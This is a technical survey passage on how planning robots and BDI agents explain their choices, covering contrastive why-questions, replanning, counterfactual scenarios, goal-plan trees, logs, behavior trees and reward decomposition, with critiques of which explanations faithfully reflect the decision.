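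Most people would expect a reason here, and a program that makes up explanations after the fact would supply one. It might say that the owner needs glasses for reading, or that the watch was overpriced. Such an answer would sound better than the robot's actual reply, but it would be false, because none of the robot's objectives concerns eyesight or value for money. It could also lead the owner to expect the robot to choose the glasses again next time. If she learns that the glasses and the watch tied, she knows she needs to tell the robot which she would rather have.

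The tie is easy to miss in the published wording, because the reply differs from the one about a worse alternative only in having "and that would not have" instead of "but that would have". Kasenberg and colleagues also wrote a cruder set of replies by hand for comparison in a user study. In that set, the answer to this question begins "For no rule-related reason", which is blunt but clearer.

The same purchase does have a reason when the foil is different. Suppose the owner asks "Why did you buy something?", meaning *instead of nothing*. The best trajectory without a purchase is to leave empty-handed, which misses two items instead of one. So the robot bought something because of its goal, and only the choice of item was arbitrary. However, the published template would word its answer misleadingly. It mentions "more important rules" whenever the real trajectory ranks higher, but leaving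 empty-handed only breaks the same rule one more time. The explanation structure would still be right, and the owner could get the correct comparison by asking how the alternative would have been worse.

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017), which lists the questions a planner should be able to answer, treats it as usually acceptable to show that the chosen plan was no worse than the proposed one. Similarly, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) requires an explanation to let the listener verify that the foil was impossible, equally good or worse. A tie meets both standards and shows that the robot made no mistake, but it does not explain why the robot bought the glasses and not the watch. The cause must lie in how the program breaks ties, perhaps in the order in which it lists the actions,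 and the explanation structure has no information about that.

### "Suppose you didn't have to"

To answer a why-question, the planner keeps the robot's rules fixed and varies its behavior. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) also lets users vary the rules and ask what the robot would then have done. In its example, the user says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." The robot hypothetically drops that goal and plans again. In reply to further questions, it says that its only rule would have been the one against theft, and that it would have left the store without breaking any rules. If the user then says "Make it so", the robot removes the goal permanently.

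Users can ask such questions to find out whether a rule made a difference. Without the norm against theft, for instance, the planner would have made the robot carry both items out, so the norm kept it from taking the watch. But if two norms forbid the same thing, removing only one changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant. When plans tie, the answer may also describe an action that the planner would have picked but that no rule made necessary. In the published dialogue, "I would have left the store" is such an answer, because the robot could have bought the glasses without breaking its remaining rule.

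Users can also change the robot's norms with direct commands. "You must not leave the store" adds a norm, and "You may leave the store" removes it. By default, a new norm outranks all older ones. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a later version could show the user what the robot would do if the norm had different priorities, and ask which is best. Because malicious users might remove norms, they also propose letting only trusted users do so, and perhaps making some moral norms permanent.

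Changing the rules can make the robot's explanations of its earlier behavior inaccurate. In one dialogue, after the shopping trip is over, the user adds the norm against leaving the store and then asks which rules the robot broke. The robot lists leaving the store as a violation, although it had no rule against this when it left. That answer correctly evaluates the trip by the current rules, but it would be wrong as an account of what the robot disregarded at the time.

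Why-questions could cause more trouble after such a change, because the system assumes that the robot behaved optimally and has no reply when the alternative ranks higher. Under the new norm, staying in the store would rank above what the robot did. To explain its past actions faithfully, the robot would need to keep a copy of the rules it had when it acted.

### Did the robot really consider the alternative?

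The planner constructs the trajectory in which the robot steals the glasses only after someone asks why it did not leave with everything, though the robot's answer sounds as if it had already considered stealing them and decided against it. An explanation composed afterward may still draw on what decided the action, rather than being a post hoc narrative. Whether this one does depends on how the second round of planning is related to the first.

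Arnold and colleagues reply that the comparison "well approximates the robot's actual reasoning process". The planner's only objective is to violate its specifications as little as possible. The robot's behavior has the property ψ because any behavior without ψ would have violated the specifications at least as much. It would be unreasonable for the robot to go through every alternative, so it presents the best one. A user who thinks this was the wrong alternative can ask about another.

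For this planner, the reply is largely right, but it simplifies how the planner rejected the theft. Before the robot moved, value iteration calculated the value of every action in every product state, including states the robot never entered. For the state in which the robot holds both items and has bought only the watch, the planner rejected walking out because it would be theft. Walking out is the decisive step in the alternative the robot later describes. The reply compares two complete plans, but value iteration keeps only the best continuation from each state, so the planner never compared the complete theft trajectory with the real one.

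A person may also ask about something that played no part in the planning. Suppose they ask why the robot never put anything back on the shelf. None of its specifications mentions putting things back, and the planner builds a state machine for this property only after the question is asked. The robot can truthfully say that putting something back would have been no better, but not that it was trying to avoid doing so.

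The algorithm would also have prevented the household robot's false explanation. That robot went through the hall because its map showed the nursery door as locked, but it said it did not want to wake the baby. Under this algorithm, step 2 would have found no route through the nursery, so the robot would have said that crossing it was impossible. But this works only if the planner uses the same map it used to choose the route. If someone has since unlocked the door and updated the map, the planner will find a route through the nursery that breaks the norm against waking the baby, and the robot will give the false explanation.

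Arnold and colleagues' reply depends on a planner that evaluates every option to find the best one. This exhaustive search makes the planner slow, and in the slides for their 2020 conference talk, Kasenberg and colleagues call it "Impractical for nontrivial domains". A planner for a real house would have to search selectively, so a later round of planning might discover an alternative that the first round never examined. If the robot then said it had rejected this alternative, it would be making up a decision.

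### Replanning when the planner can miss the best plan

Researchers in classical planning, which looks for a sequence of actions leading from a known situation to a goal, had already developed explanations based on replanning. Fox and colleagues proposed running the plan up to the point where the questioner would have acted differently, inserting the questioner's action and planning again from there. They noticed that the planner might undo the inserted action and return to its original plan. Even a planner forbidden to revisit the earlier state can rejoin the original plan a few steps later. They suggest that the explanation can then compare the costs of the two routes.

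The shopping robot has a similar difficulty. If the owner asks why it didn't pick up the watch, the foil is that it picks up the watch at some point. The robot can satisfy this by picking up the watch, putting it back and buying the glasses as before. The result is a tie, so the owner doesn't learn why the robot left the watch in the shop. To find out, she would have to ask why it didn't bring the watch home.

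In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues studied which questions people ask about plans. They showed 15 participants videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, 157 of which were why-questions. The most common kind, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included a certain action instead of leaving it out. "Why did you buy the glasses?" is one of these, so robots that explain themselves will need a good way to report ties.

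Krarup and colleagues turn each question into a constraint and add it to the planning problem. In their warehouse example, the user doubts that a robot called Jerry needs to drive from shelf 4 to shelf 5. The system forbids that move, the planner solves the altered problem, and the user compares the new plan with the original. The user can then add more constraints until satisfied. The method handles seven kinds of question, which cover 151 of the 168 questions. Krarup and colleagues compare plans by a cost, which by default is the time the plan takes. Kasenberg and colleagues compare them by the rules they violate, and allow any question that can be written as a suitable formula.

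Their planner does not have to find the best plan, so the user's alternative may turn out to be better. The user then ends up with an improved plan, but Krarup and colleagues warn that their explanations "cannot directly address questions the user might have about the planning process". Chakraborti and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining a planning algorithm from explaining the problem it solved. If the user finds a faster route for Jerry in this way and asks why the planner didn't choose it, the accurate answer is that the planner never found it, or gave up on it too early. Comparing the two plans can't show which happened, though a record of the search could.

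### Chance, ignorance and delay

Kasenberg and colleagues' planner can handle uncertain outcomes, but their explanation algorithm assumes that every action has a single, certain result. If outcomes were uncertain, there would be no single alternative trajectory to compare with the real one, and bad luck would distort the comparison. For example, if the robot dropped the glasses on the way to the till and went home with nothing, buying the watch would have turned out better, but the robot could not have predicted that when it chose. A faithful explanation would have to refer to the chances the planner calculated, and Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how a robot should describe these to people.

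The algorithm also assumes that the robot knows exactly how its surroundings work and can observe everything relevant. Arnold and colleagues ask how a robot should mention gaps in its knowledge, and how it could encourage people to correct its mistakes. Belle's definitions allow for robots with incomplete or false beliefs. Under these definitions, an explanation can also be a piece of information that would have let the robot reach its goal.

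Answering a why-question can be slow. It can require two more rounds of planning, the second with an additional formula, and the running time is exponential in the number of formulas. Follow-up questions are much faster to answer because the robot reads the answers from memory. Arnold and colleagues point out that a person in a street or a hospital room can't wait for a full audit of the system, and acknowledge that their method is not yet efficient enough for such situations.

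### Why was it impossible?

When the robot says that it was impossible to buy everything, its owner will probably want to know why. The explanation structure contains only the type of answer, not the reason. The robot's model of the shop records whether it can afford each item, but the algorithm does not search for the reason everything could not be bought. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reasoning is "conspicuously absent".

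Fox and colleagues explained that this is hard because a program may have to search all the possibilities to prove that there is no plan, and such a search does not easily turn into a short argument. Chakraborti and colleagues describe one way around this, which is to change the problem until it has a solution and offer the change as an explanation. Researchers call such a change an *excuse*. The shopping robot's excuse could be that it needed more money.

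*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) still described the problem as "largely open and understudied". Its method looks for waypoints that every successful plan must pass through, and explains why no plan works by showing that one of them is unreachable. To buy both items one at a time, the robot would have to reach a state in which it has bought one and can still afford the other. It can't reach that state, which points fairly directly to the lack of money.

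*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses language models to let people ask about a planning problem in ordinary language. If the problem has no solution, the system identifies sets of goals that the user could give up to make it solvable. In the shop, the user would learn that giving up either purchase would be enough. This would help the user decide what to do next, but the user would not learn that money was the obstacle.

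Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, start from the behavior the user wants and ask how the planning problem would have to change. The user describes the behavior in a version of LTL for finite trajectories. An *existential* counterfactual scenario is the smallest change that makes at least one successful plan show that behavior, and a *universal* one is the smallest change that makes every successful plan show it. The changes can affect the starting situation, the goal or the conditions under which an action is possible.

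In one example, a driver has to deliver meat and coffee by truck. The truck is at the depot, the driver is at the coffee shop, and the driver can't walk between them. No plan exists, so none can be compared with a foil. An existential scenario solves the problem by placing the driver at the depot. If the user then wants every plan to bring the truck back to the depot after the deliveries, a universal scenario adds this to the goal.

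A counterfactual scenario could give the shopping robot the missing explanation that it could have bought both items with enough money. But the smallest change might be less sensible, such as marking the watch as already paid for before the robot arrives. Gigante and colleagues therefore allow constraints that rule out implausible scenarios, such as a truck starting in two places at once. They also prove that in five of the six cases they study, deciding whether a scenario exists within a given number of changes is as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. For the sixth, in which all plans must comply and only the conditions for actions may change, they prove only an upper limit on the difficulty, and that limit is higher. They have not yet developed efficient algorithms for finding these scenarios.

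When something was impossible, the planner had no alternative to weigh, so a counterfactual scenario leaves out nothing about its choice. Such a scenario is less suitable when the robot had an option and rejected it. If the owner asks why the robot didn't bring home both items, "I would have done so if I had had more money" is true, but it leaves out that the robot could have stolen one and that a norm kept it from doing so.

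*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) also explains a robot's decisions by what would have had to be different for it to act otherwise. Its robots are controlled by behavior trees, which select among prepared behaviors by checking conditions. In one example, a robot ends a memory exercise after the user makes a mistake, and a caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence instead. The robot answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. This answer gives the caregiver the exact threshold behind the decision, but not what ending the exercise was meant to achieve.

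## How does a robot built from beliefs, goals and ready-made plans explain itself?

The shopping robot's planner makes a new plan for each task by comparing outcomes. Many robots instead choose from a library of plans that programmers wrote in advance. A widely used design for such robots is the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are the information, possibly incomplete or wrong, that it has about its surroundings. Its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. The names come from everyday psychology, but each refers to an item in a program.

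Every plan in the library has a trigger, a condition and a body. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* describes a domestic robot with several plans for bringing its owner a beer. One plan has the condition that the robot is at the fridge and believes there is beer inside, and its body makes the robot take one out, while another makes the robot order more if it is at the fridge and doesn't believe there is beer inside. When the owner asks for a beer, the robot collects the plans with a matching trigger, discards those whose conditions are false according to its beliefs, and commits to one of the rest. The steps in the body may be actions or further goals, which trigger further plans.

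This process doesn't require the robot to predict how each option would turn out. Unlike the shopping robot, a basic BDI agent has no planner that could find the best trajectory for a foil, so it has to explain its actions by the plans it had and the conditions it checked.

### Three ways to get coffee

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, represents an agent's options as a *goal-plan tree*. The lowest nodes are actions, and the nodes above them are goals. Each action has preconditions that must hold before the agent can do it and postconditions that hold afterwards. For some goals, the agent must complete all of the child nodes, in a fixed order or in any order. For others, it picks one. An option may have a condition that determines when it is available.

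The running example comes from earlier work by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?* An agent that wants coffee can pick one of three options:

- *Kitchen coffee* is free but bad, and requires a staff card. The agent gets a card (its own or a colleague's), goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee.
- *Office coffee* is free and good, but a colleague called Ann must be in her office. The agent goes there, takes a coffee pod and makes the coffee.
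- *Shop coffee* is very good but expensive. The agent needs money, and it goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee.

Suppose the agent has its own card and some money, a colleague's card is also available, and Ann is out. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone then asks, "Why did you fetch your own card?"

### Reading reasons off the tree

Winikoff and his colleagues wanted their agents to give the kinds of reasons people give. They drew on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their choices by citing desires, beliefs and *valuings*, which express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. Someone explaining a winter holiday might say she wanted to ski, she thought there would be snow, or she loves snow. In their agents' explanations, a valuing is a preference for one option over another.

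Winikoff gives a rule for finding each kind of reason in the tree. For desires, he takes the goals above the action but leaves out any that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".

The beliefs in an explanation come from three places. The first is the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it, except those that an earlier step in the plan was there to bring about. The second is the conditions attached to the action and to the goals above it. The third is the false conditions that ruled out other options. If another option was available when the agent chose, the explanation also includes a valuing, which is a statement that the agent preferred the option it took.

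These rules produce six factors for the question about the card. Only two remain if the questioner instead asks, "Why did you fetch your own card and not your colleague's?"

| Factor in the full answer | Where it comes from | Kept if the foil is the colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | No |
| I had my own card | Condition of the action | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Condition of the kitchen option | No |
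| Ann was not in her office | Condition that ruled out office coffee | No |
| I preferred my own card to my colleague's | Choice between the cards | Yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Choice between the three sources | No |

Winikoff's method uses the foil to filter the full answer. It drops every goal that the action and the foil share, along with the conditions of those goals. Fetching either card would have served the goal of getting kitchen coffee, for example, so that goal and its condition can't explain why the agent fetched one card and not the other. The method keeps the choice at which the action and the foil diverge, and any choices below it on the agent's side. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff bases this last step on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, since someone who asks about the card presumably found nothing odd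 in what the agent did before.

None of the six factors is a norm, although a norm may well have shaped the tree. The agent can take a pod only if Ann is in her office. This might be because her door is locked when she is away, or because it would be wrong to take her pods in her absence. The tree contains the same condition in both cases, so the agent will cite Ann's absence but can't say whether a norm is the reason for the condition. If the programmers never wrote a plan for taking pods without asking, the agent also can't say that it rejected this option, because it never had it.

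The method in *Why Bad Coffee?* adds two kinds of reason that the table lacks. An agent can explain a preparatory step by the later step it makes possible, as in "I needed to go to the kitchen in order to get coffee". It can also mention an option that failed. If Ann leaves for a meeting just before the agent reaches her office, the agent goes to the shop and explains that it had already tried to get office coffee. The algorithm takes time proportional to the size of its input, while the shopping robot's replanning takes exponential time.

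A robot's preparatory steps often puzzle people. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that a user asks to put cups in the dishwasher. The table with the cups is closer, but the robot first goes to the dishwasher and opens it, because it can't open the door while holding anything. To explain an action like this that the user is unlikely to expect, the paper's algorithm collects the conditions attached to the robot's current intentions and the upcoming actions meant to change those conditions.

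### When the questioner doesn't name a foil

When no foil is stated, Winikoff's method finds every valid foil and keeps any factor that would pass the filter for at least one of them. A foil is valid if, at some choice, it could have been the first step of one option and the real action the first step of another. Fetching the card has three valid foils: fetching the colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop.

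In this example, the treatment of unstated foils gives a combined answer as long as the full one, because Winikoff's rules keep all six factors when the foil is going to the shop. The rules even keep the agent's preference for its own card over its colleague's, which has no bearing on why it didn't go to the shop. They keep it because the agent chose between the cards only after choosing the kitchen, and the filter keeps every choice on the kitchen side of the tree.

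Winikoff also measured how much a stated foil shortens the answers. He generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and two to five children per goal, settings based on a published tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, the program made up a run in which the agent performed that action, then compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each valid foil. Contrastive answers can never be longer than full ones, because they only filter out factors. As full answers grew beyond ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed about the same size. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics system.

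The test supports the claim that the method scales to large plan libraries, provided the questioner names the foil. It didn't cover questions with unstated foils, where the reduction in factors may be much smaller. Counting factors also can't show whether people find the short answers better. Winikoff investigated that in a separate study, with mixed results.

### Is "I preferred it" a reason?

One of the two factors in the answer is the valuing "I preferred my own card to my colleague's". The only evidence for this preference in Winikoff's basic tree is that both cards were available and the agent took its own. If the agent had picked its own card at random, the method would have reported the same preference. The questioner does learn that the colleague's card was available, which rules out one possible explanation, but otherwise the answer only restates the choice.

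Many BDI agents choose between plans without using preferences. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues point out in *No Pizza for You* that the choice is often left to the programmer, who may settle it by the order of the plans in a file. If the agent took its own card because that plan came first, "I preferred my own card" would be a misleading explanation, just as it would be misleading for the shopping robot to say it preferred the glasses to the watch.

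Winikoff's trees do have a type of goal whose options the agent tries in a fixed order. For these goals, the method's explanations include no valuings, only that the options earlier in the order were unavailable. If the agent's own card comes first, there are no earlier options to mention, and the answer to the question about the two cards is just "I had my own card". That is true, but the agent also had access to its colleague's card, and the answer leaves out that the order decided between them.

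One way to address this problem is to attach explicit *value effects* to the options. *Why Bad Coffee?* gives each source of coffee a quality, a cost and a distance. An agent that went to the shop can then say that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most to it. An agent that went to the kitchen can say that it accepted worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. The questioner can check these answers, disagree with them, and use them to predict what the agent will do. For example, an agent that cares most about cost should stop using the kitchen if it starts charging more than the shop.

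But an explanation that cites value effects is faithful only if the agent used them to choose. The kitchen is cheaper and the shop has better coffee, so a program that looked for an advantage after the choice was made would find one either way. If the agent had just taken the first plan in the file, an explanation based on price would be a post hoc narrative, even though its claims about the coffee were all true.

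Cranefield and colleagues describe an agent whose value effects do determine its choice. It serves meals to an elderly user, and its plans carry numbers for their effects on values such as health, wealth and the user's desires. Ordering pizza from a large chain adds 20 to desire, and eating it subtracts 5 from health. Eating a frozen meal adds 10 to health. The agent also tracks the current level S(v) of each value v, which falls over time if nothing is done for it, and compares that level with a target T(v). The current importance of a value when the agent is pursuing goal g is

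CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v)),

where the salience sal(v, g) is how much the value matters for that goal, and f is a function that turns the shortfall into a degree of urgency. A separate program searches the goal-plan tree for the choices with the best weighted sum of values, and the agent follows them. This agent does compare predicted results, so it has a planner.

Suppose the user has eaten badly all week and the agent serves a frozen meal instead of the pizza she wanted. It can truthfully say that her health level was far below its target, and that this outweighed her wish for pizza. To give that answer later, it needs a record of the levels at the time, because the same agent with the same plans might have ordered pizza a week earlier. It also can't explain the numbers its designers supplied. It can report that pizza lowers health by 5 points, but not why the number is 5 rather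 than 15.

Winikoff suggests that his method might extend to agents without a BDI structure, by modeling their observed behavior and ascribing beliefs and intentions to them. The problem with valuings would then extend to the desires and beliefs in the explanation, because they too would be inferred from behavior. Such a model might predict the agent's behavior well without capturing what produces it.

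### Answers from a log

*The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) presents a prototype that answers questions using a log of what happened inside an agent, whereas a goal-plan tree shows what the agent could have done. The prototype works with agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. While an agent runs, the software records changes in its beliefs and goals, the conditions it checks, the plans it selects and the actions it takes.

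When a user asks about an action, the software searches backwards for the plan that contained it, and then for what led the agent to select that plan. It reports that the plan's condition was true and that a certain goal or new belief called for a plan. The software stops there, but the user can click on a belief in the answer to see where it came from, and may eventually reach something the robot perceived. A dictionary written for each application translates the program's terms into English. Koeman and colleagues tried the system on an example robot that lifts rubble and on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The aircraft program's developers thought the explanations would be useful to its operators, but there was no formal evaluation.

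An answer of this kind explains why the plan was eligible, but not why the agent chose it over another eligible plan. By default, Gwendolen picks the first eligible plan in program order, and the log records which plans were eligible, so the software could report that the chosen plan came first. However, the published rules for constructing answers don't include this reason.

Davies and Esfandiari's method uses a log to answer contrastive questions, which ask why the robot did one thing instead of another (the foil). It finds the plan that produced the action, then picks the library plan that contains the foil and has the most similar conditions. It lists the conditions that only the foil's plan requires, and searches the log for the last event that made each of them false. If the owner asks why the domestic robot ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge, the method finds that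 the robot had just lost its belief that there was beer in the fridge. Winikoff's method would also cite the lack of beer, but not the moment when the robot found out.

An explanation that cites a belief can merely restate the choice, just as one that cites a valuing can. In another of their examples, a self-driving car turns left at an intersection where it usually turns right. The plan for turning right requires the belief that the route goes right, and the log shows that the car had dropped this belief. "I turned left because my route no longer went right" is accurate but adds almost nothing. A passenger would want the explanation to cite the report of heavy traffic to the right, which appears earlier in the log. The method can trace the turn back to that report only if the log links each event to the one that caused it.

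Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that their method can't explain why an agent chose one eligible plan over another unless the program recorded the reason, such as an ordering, a priority or a tie-breaking rule. In the example of the two staff cards, the method would find no event that had made the colleague's card unavailable, so it couldn't give a reason for the choice. That answer is less satisfying than "I preferred my own card", but it doesn't go beyond the evidence.

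In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) turn a single log into one account for programmers and another, in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions, for the system's designers. They have not yet built the version for end users. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2021) allow for a person whose picture of what happened differs from the agent's. The person and the agent share their versions step by step until they find where these differ or conclude that they agree.

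### Behavior trees and belief tracing

A behavior tree also arranges prepared behaviors under larger tasks. Its inner nodes control the order of execution. For example, a sequence node runs its children one after another, and a fallback node tries the next child if one fails. In *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, Han, Giger and colleagues (2021) used such trees for a robot that collects gearbox parts. They sorted the nodes into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. To answer "Why are you doing this?", their program climbs from the current action to the nearest node above it with a different name, and joins the two names with "in order to". A robot raising its torso will say that it is doing so in order to detect a screw. The program can also explain failures by finding which child of a fallback node failed, as in "I could not go pick screw because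 check if grasped failed".

The higher node did start the action, so the answer identifies a real cause. But the purpose it states is only the node's label. If a programmer renamed the node for detecting screws "help the workers", the robot would behave exactly as before but say it was raising its torso to help the workers. Arnold and colleagues' complaint about robots that claim to be helping would fully apply to this robot.

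The coffee agent's explanation ends with beliefs such as "Ann was not in her office", but the listener may want to know why the agent held them. Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, answer such questions for a robot that arranges objects on a table. The robot's knowledge consists of logical rules and facts, from which a program derives its other beliefs and its plans. *Belief tracing* starts from a belief and finds the rules that would lead to it. It keeps the rules whose premises the robot also believes, then repeats the search for each premise until no more rules apply. For instance, if the robot believes that an object is unstable, tracing finds that the object has a small base, and that the robot inferred this because the object is big and rests on a small object.

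The program uses the same rules to give purposive explanations of actions, which are based on what an action contributed to the plan. To explain why the robot picked up a blue block first, the program looks for a later action that picking up the blue block made possible. It answers that the robot had to pick up the orange block, which was under the blue one.

To explain why the robot did not do something, the program looks for a rule that prevented it. When asked why it didn't put the blue block on a tennis ball, the robot replies that the ball has an irregular surface. The robot's rules do forbid this, but that may not be why the block went elsewhere. The robot only needed to move the block out of the way, which it could do by putting it on the table, so it might have ignored the ball even if the ball had been flat. When asked why it didn't pick up a toy pig, the robot says that the pig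 is not related to the goal, and that may be the better answer about the tennis ball too.

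## How does a planner explain a choice made by weighing costs and chances?

Suppose a robot can reach its destination by either of two corridors, one quicker and the other less crowded. Its planner adds up the expected costs of each and picks the corridor with the lower total. Belief tracing can't explain this choice, because no rule excluded the other corridor. The robot has to explain it using those costs, and a single total doesn't show what went into it.

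### Keeping the parts of the score separate

Planners of this kind usually score actions by *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking that action now and then following the planner's *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to every state. Costs count as negative rewards. For each step of delay, the planner multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* below 1, so later rewards count for less. Some robots calculate Q-values from a model of their surroundings, and others estimate them by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*.

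Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep a separate Q-value for each type of reward and add these values together to compare actions:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Suppose the robot in the corridors wants to save time and avoid crowds, and its planner has these values:

| | Time | Crowding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
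| Route A | −6 | −1 | −7 |
| Route B | −4 | −5 | −9 |
| A minus B | −2 | +4 | +2 |

The last row is a *reward difference explanation*. Route A scores 2 points higher overall because it gains 4 on crowding and loses 2 on time. These numbers already include the planner's weights, so a listener who would rather arrive sooner can see that they disagree with the robot about how much crowding should count. The robot would also have to explain what a point stands for, since "four points less crowding" means little to anyone who didn't build the planner.

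Such a list becomes hard to follow with ten or more objectives. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Suppose route A is better by 4 points on crowding, 3 on noise and 1 on battery charge, but worse by 5 on time and 1 on the number of turns. The algorithm adds up the advantages, largest first, until they exceed the total disadvantage of 6, which takes crowding and noise (7 points). It then looks for the fewest disadvantages that make both of these advantages necessary. Time is enough, because its 5 points outweigh the 4 from crowding alone. The robot can therefore answer that less crowding and less noise outweighed the longer trip. It leaves out battery charge because A would have won without that advantage.

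### When the separate values are wrong

A robot that learns its Q-values can learn the parts badly. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), learned each part as if it were the only one that mattered. If the robot will later have to choose between a fast corridor and an empty one, HRA calculates the value for time as if the robot will take the fast one, and the value for crowding as if it will take the empty one. Their sum describes a trip that the robot can't make. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action with the best total and update every part as if the robot will take that action. They prove that the parts then converge to the correct values for the best policy, provided the program stores the values in a table. Large problems require neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

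The methods were compared in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, where reaching the treasure ends the game. The HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept moving right, into a wall. Its separate values showed that it expected extra gold from any move that didn't end the game, because the value for gold was calculated as if the agent would fetch the gold next, which it never did.

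If this agent had said "I moved right because I expected to collect gold as well as the treasure", its explanation would have been faithful even though its prediction was wrong, because it chose the move based on that expectation. The engineer needs to know about the mistake to correct it, as with the robot whose records wrongly showed no drink in the refrigerator.

Another case study used a simulated moon lander. Its reward included *shaping rewards*, which are hints that help an agent learn, such as points for being near the landing pad and penalties for speed. The separate values showed that when the lander fired its main engine just above the ground, it did so mainly because of the hints about speed and distance, and that the rewards for the outcome of the landing hardly mattered. Someone who explained the maneuver just by watching it would almost certainly have said that the lander fired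 the engine to avoid a crash, which would be a good reason to fire it that close to the ground.

These demonstrations were for engineers and didn't include a user study. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) think such explanations may help laypeople see how rewards influence a decision, but that people need more before they can act on them. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends the method to actor-critic agents, in which one component chooses the actions and another estimates their value. The estimates are used to train the component that chooses actions, not to choose them, so they are weaker evidence of why the agent did something.

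### Showing what another plan would have cost

Reward decomposition compares two actions at one moment, while *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) compares whole policies. The paper's robot drives through a building, and its planner minimizes a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas.

To explain a route, the system calculates the expected result for each objective separately. Then, for each objective, it searches for a policy that improves that objective by a required amount while worsening the others as little as possible. These alternatives are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy is better on one objective without being worse on another. If no alternative would improve on the robot's route for a given objective, the robot says so. Otherwise it fills in a template to say, for example,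 that it could have arrived 5 minutes sooner by another route, but the expected number of collisions would have been 0.4 higher, and the time saved was not worth that increase.

The template has the robot say "I decided not to do that", although the system looks for the alternative separately, as the shopping robot's planner does. The verdict is still right, because the planner had already found that no policy has a lower total cost. But the words "not worth" can mislead, because an owner may prefer a route that no weighted sum would rank first. Suppose one route has a cost of 0 for time and 10 for crowding, another has 10 for time and 0 for crowding, and a third has 6 for each. Whatever weights the owner sets, one of the first two routes will have a lower weighted total than the third. The system could still offer the third route as an alternative and say that it was not worth the loss,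 even to an owner who prefers it.

Intrusiveness has no natural unit. The planner assigns penalty points to private and semi-private areas and adds them up, but the sum would mean nothing to a listener. The robot therefore reports counts, for instance that it expects to be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. People can understand these counts, but the counts don't show how many minutes the planner would spend to avoid one more private room.

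Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people notice when a robot has the wrong priorities. They recruited 106 people online and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers. Each remaining participant received preferences expressed as prices, such as one dollar per second of travel. In three scenarios, they judged whether the robot's route was the best available for those preferences. In some scenarios, the robot had planned with different preferences. All participants saw the route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 also saw the alternatives and explanations.

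The odds of a correct judgment were 3.8 times as high with explanations. The paper's discussion overstates this as people being 3.8 times more likely to be correct. Its statistical model implies that, with explanations, a typical participant's chance of being right rose from about 68% to 89% when the robot shared the participant's preferences, and from about 44% to 75% when it didn't. Without explanations, people were wrong more often than right about a robot that didn't share their preferences, yet they were about as confident in these judgments as in the others.

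The explanations showed the alternative routes on a map, so some participants may have spotted a better route themselves. The study can't separate the benefit of seeing the routes from the benefit of being told the robot's reasons.

### Guessing what the questioner would have preferred

Sukkerd and colleagues' robot has to search for alternatives because it isn't told which one the questioner has in mind. *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* (Korpan and Epstein, 2018) instead has the robot assume an objective for the questioner. Its method, Why-Plan, answers the question "Why does your plan go this way?" In the paper's example, the robot plans to avoid crowds and assumes that the person would have taken the shortest path. It makes one plan for each objective and scores each plan on both objectives.

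In the example, the robot's route scores 9.6 worse on distance and 6,729 better on crowding. Why-Plan converts such differences into words using ranges a user sets in advance. The robot says that there "may be a somewhat shorter way" but that its own is "a lot less crowded".

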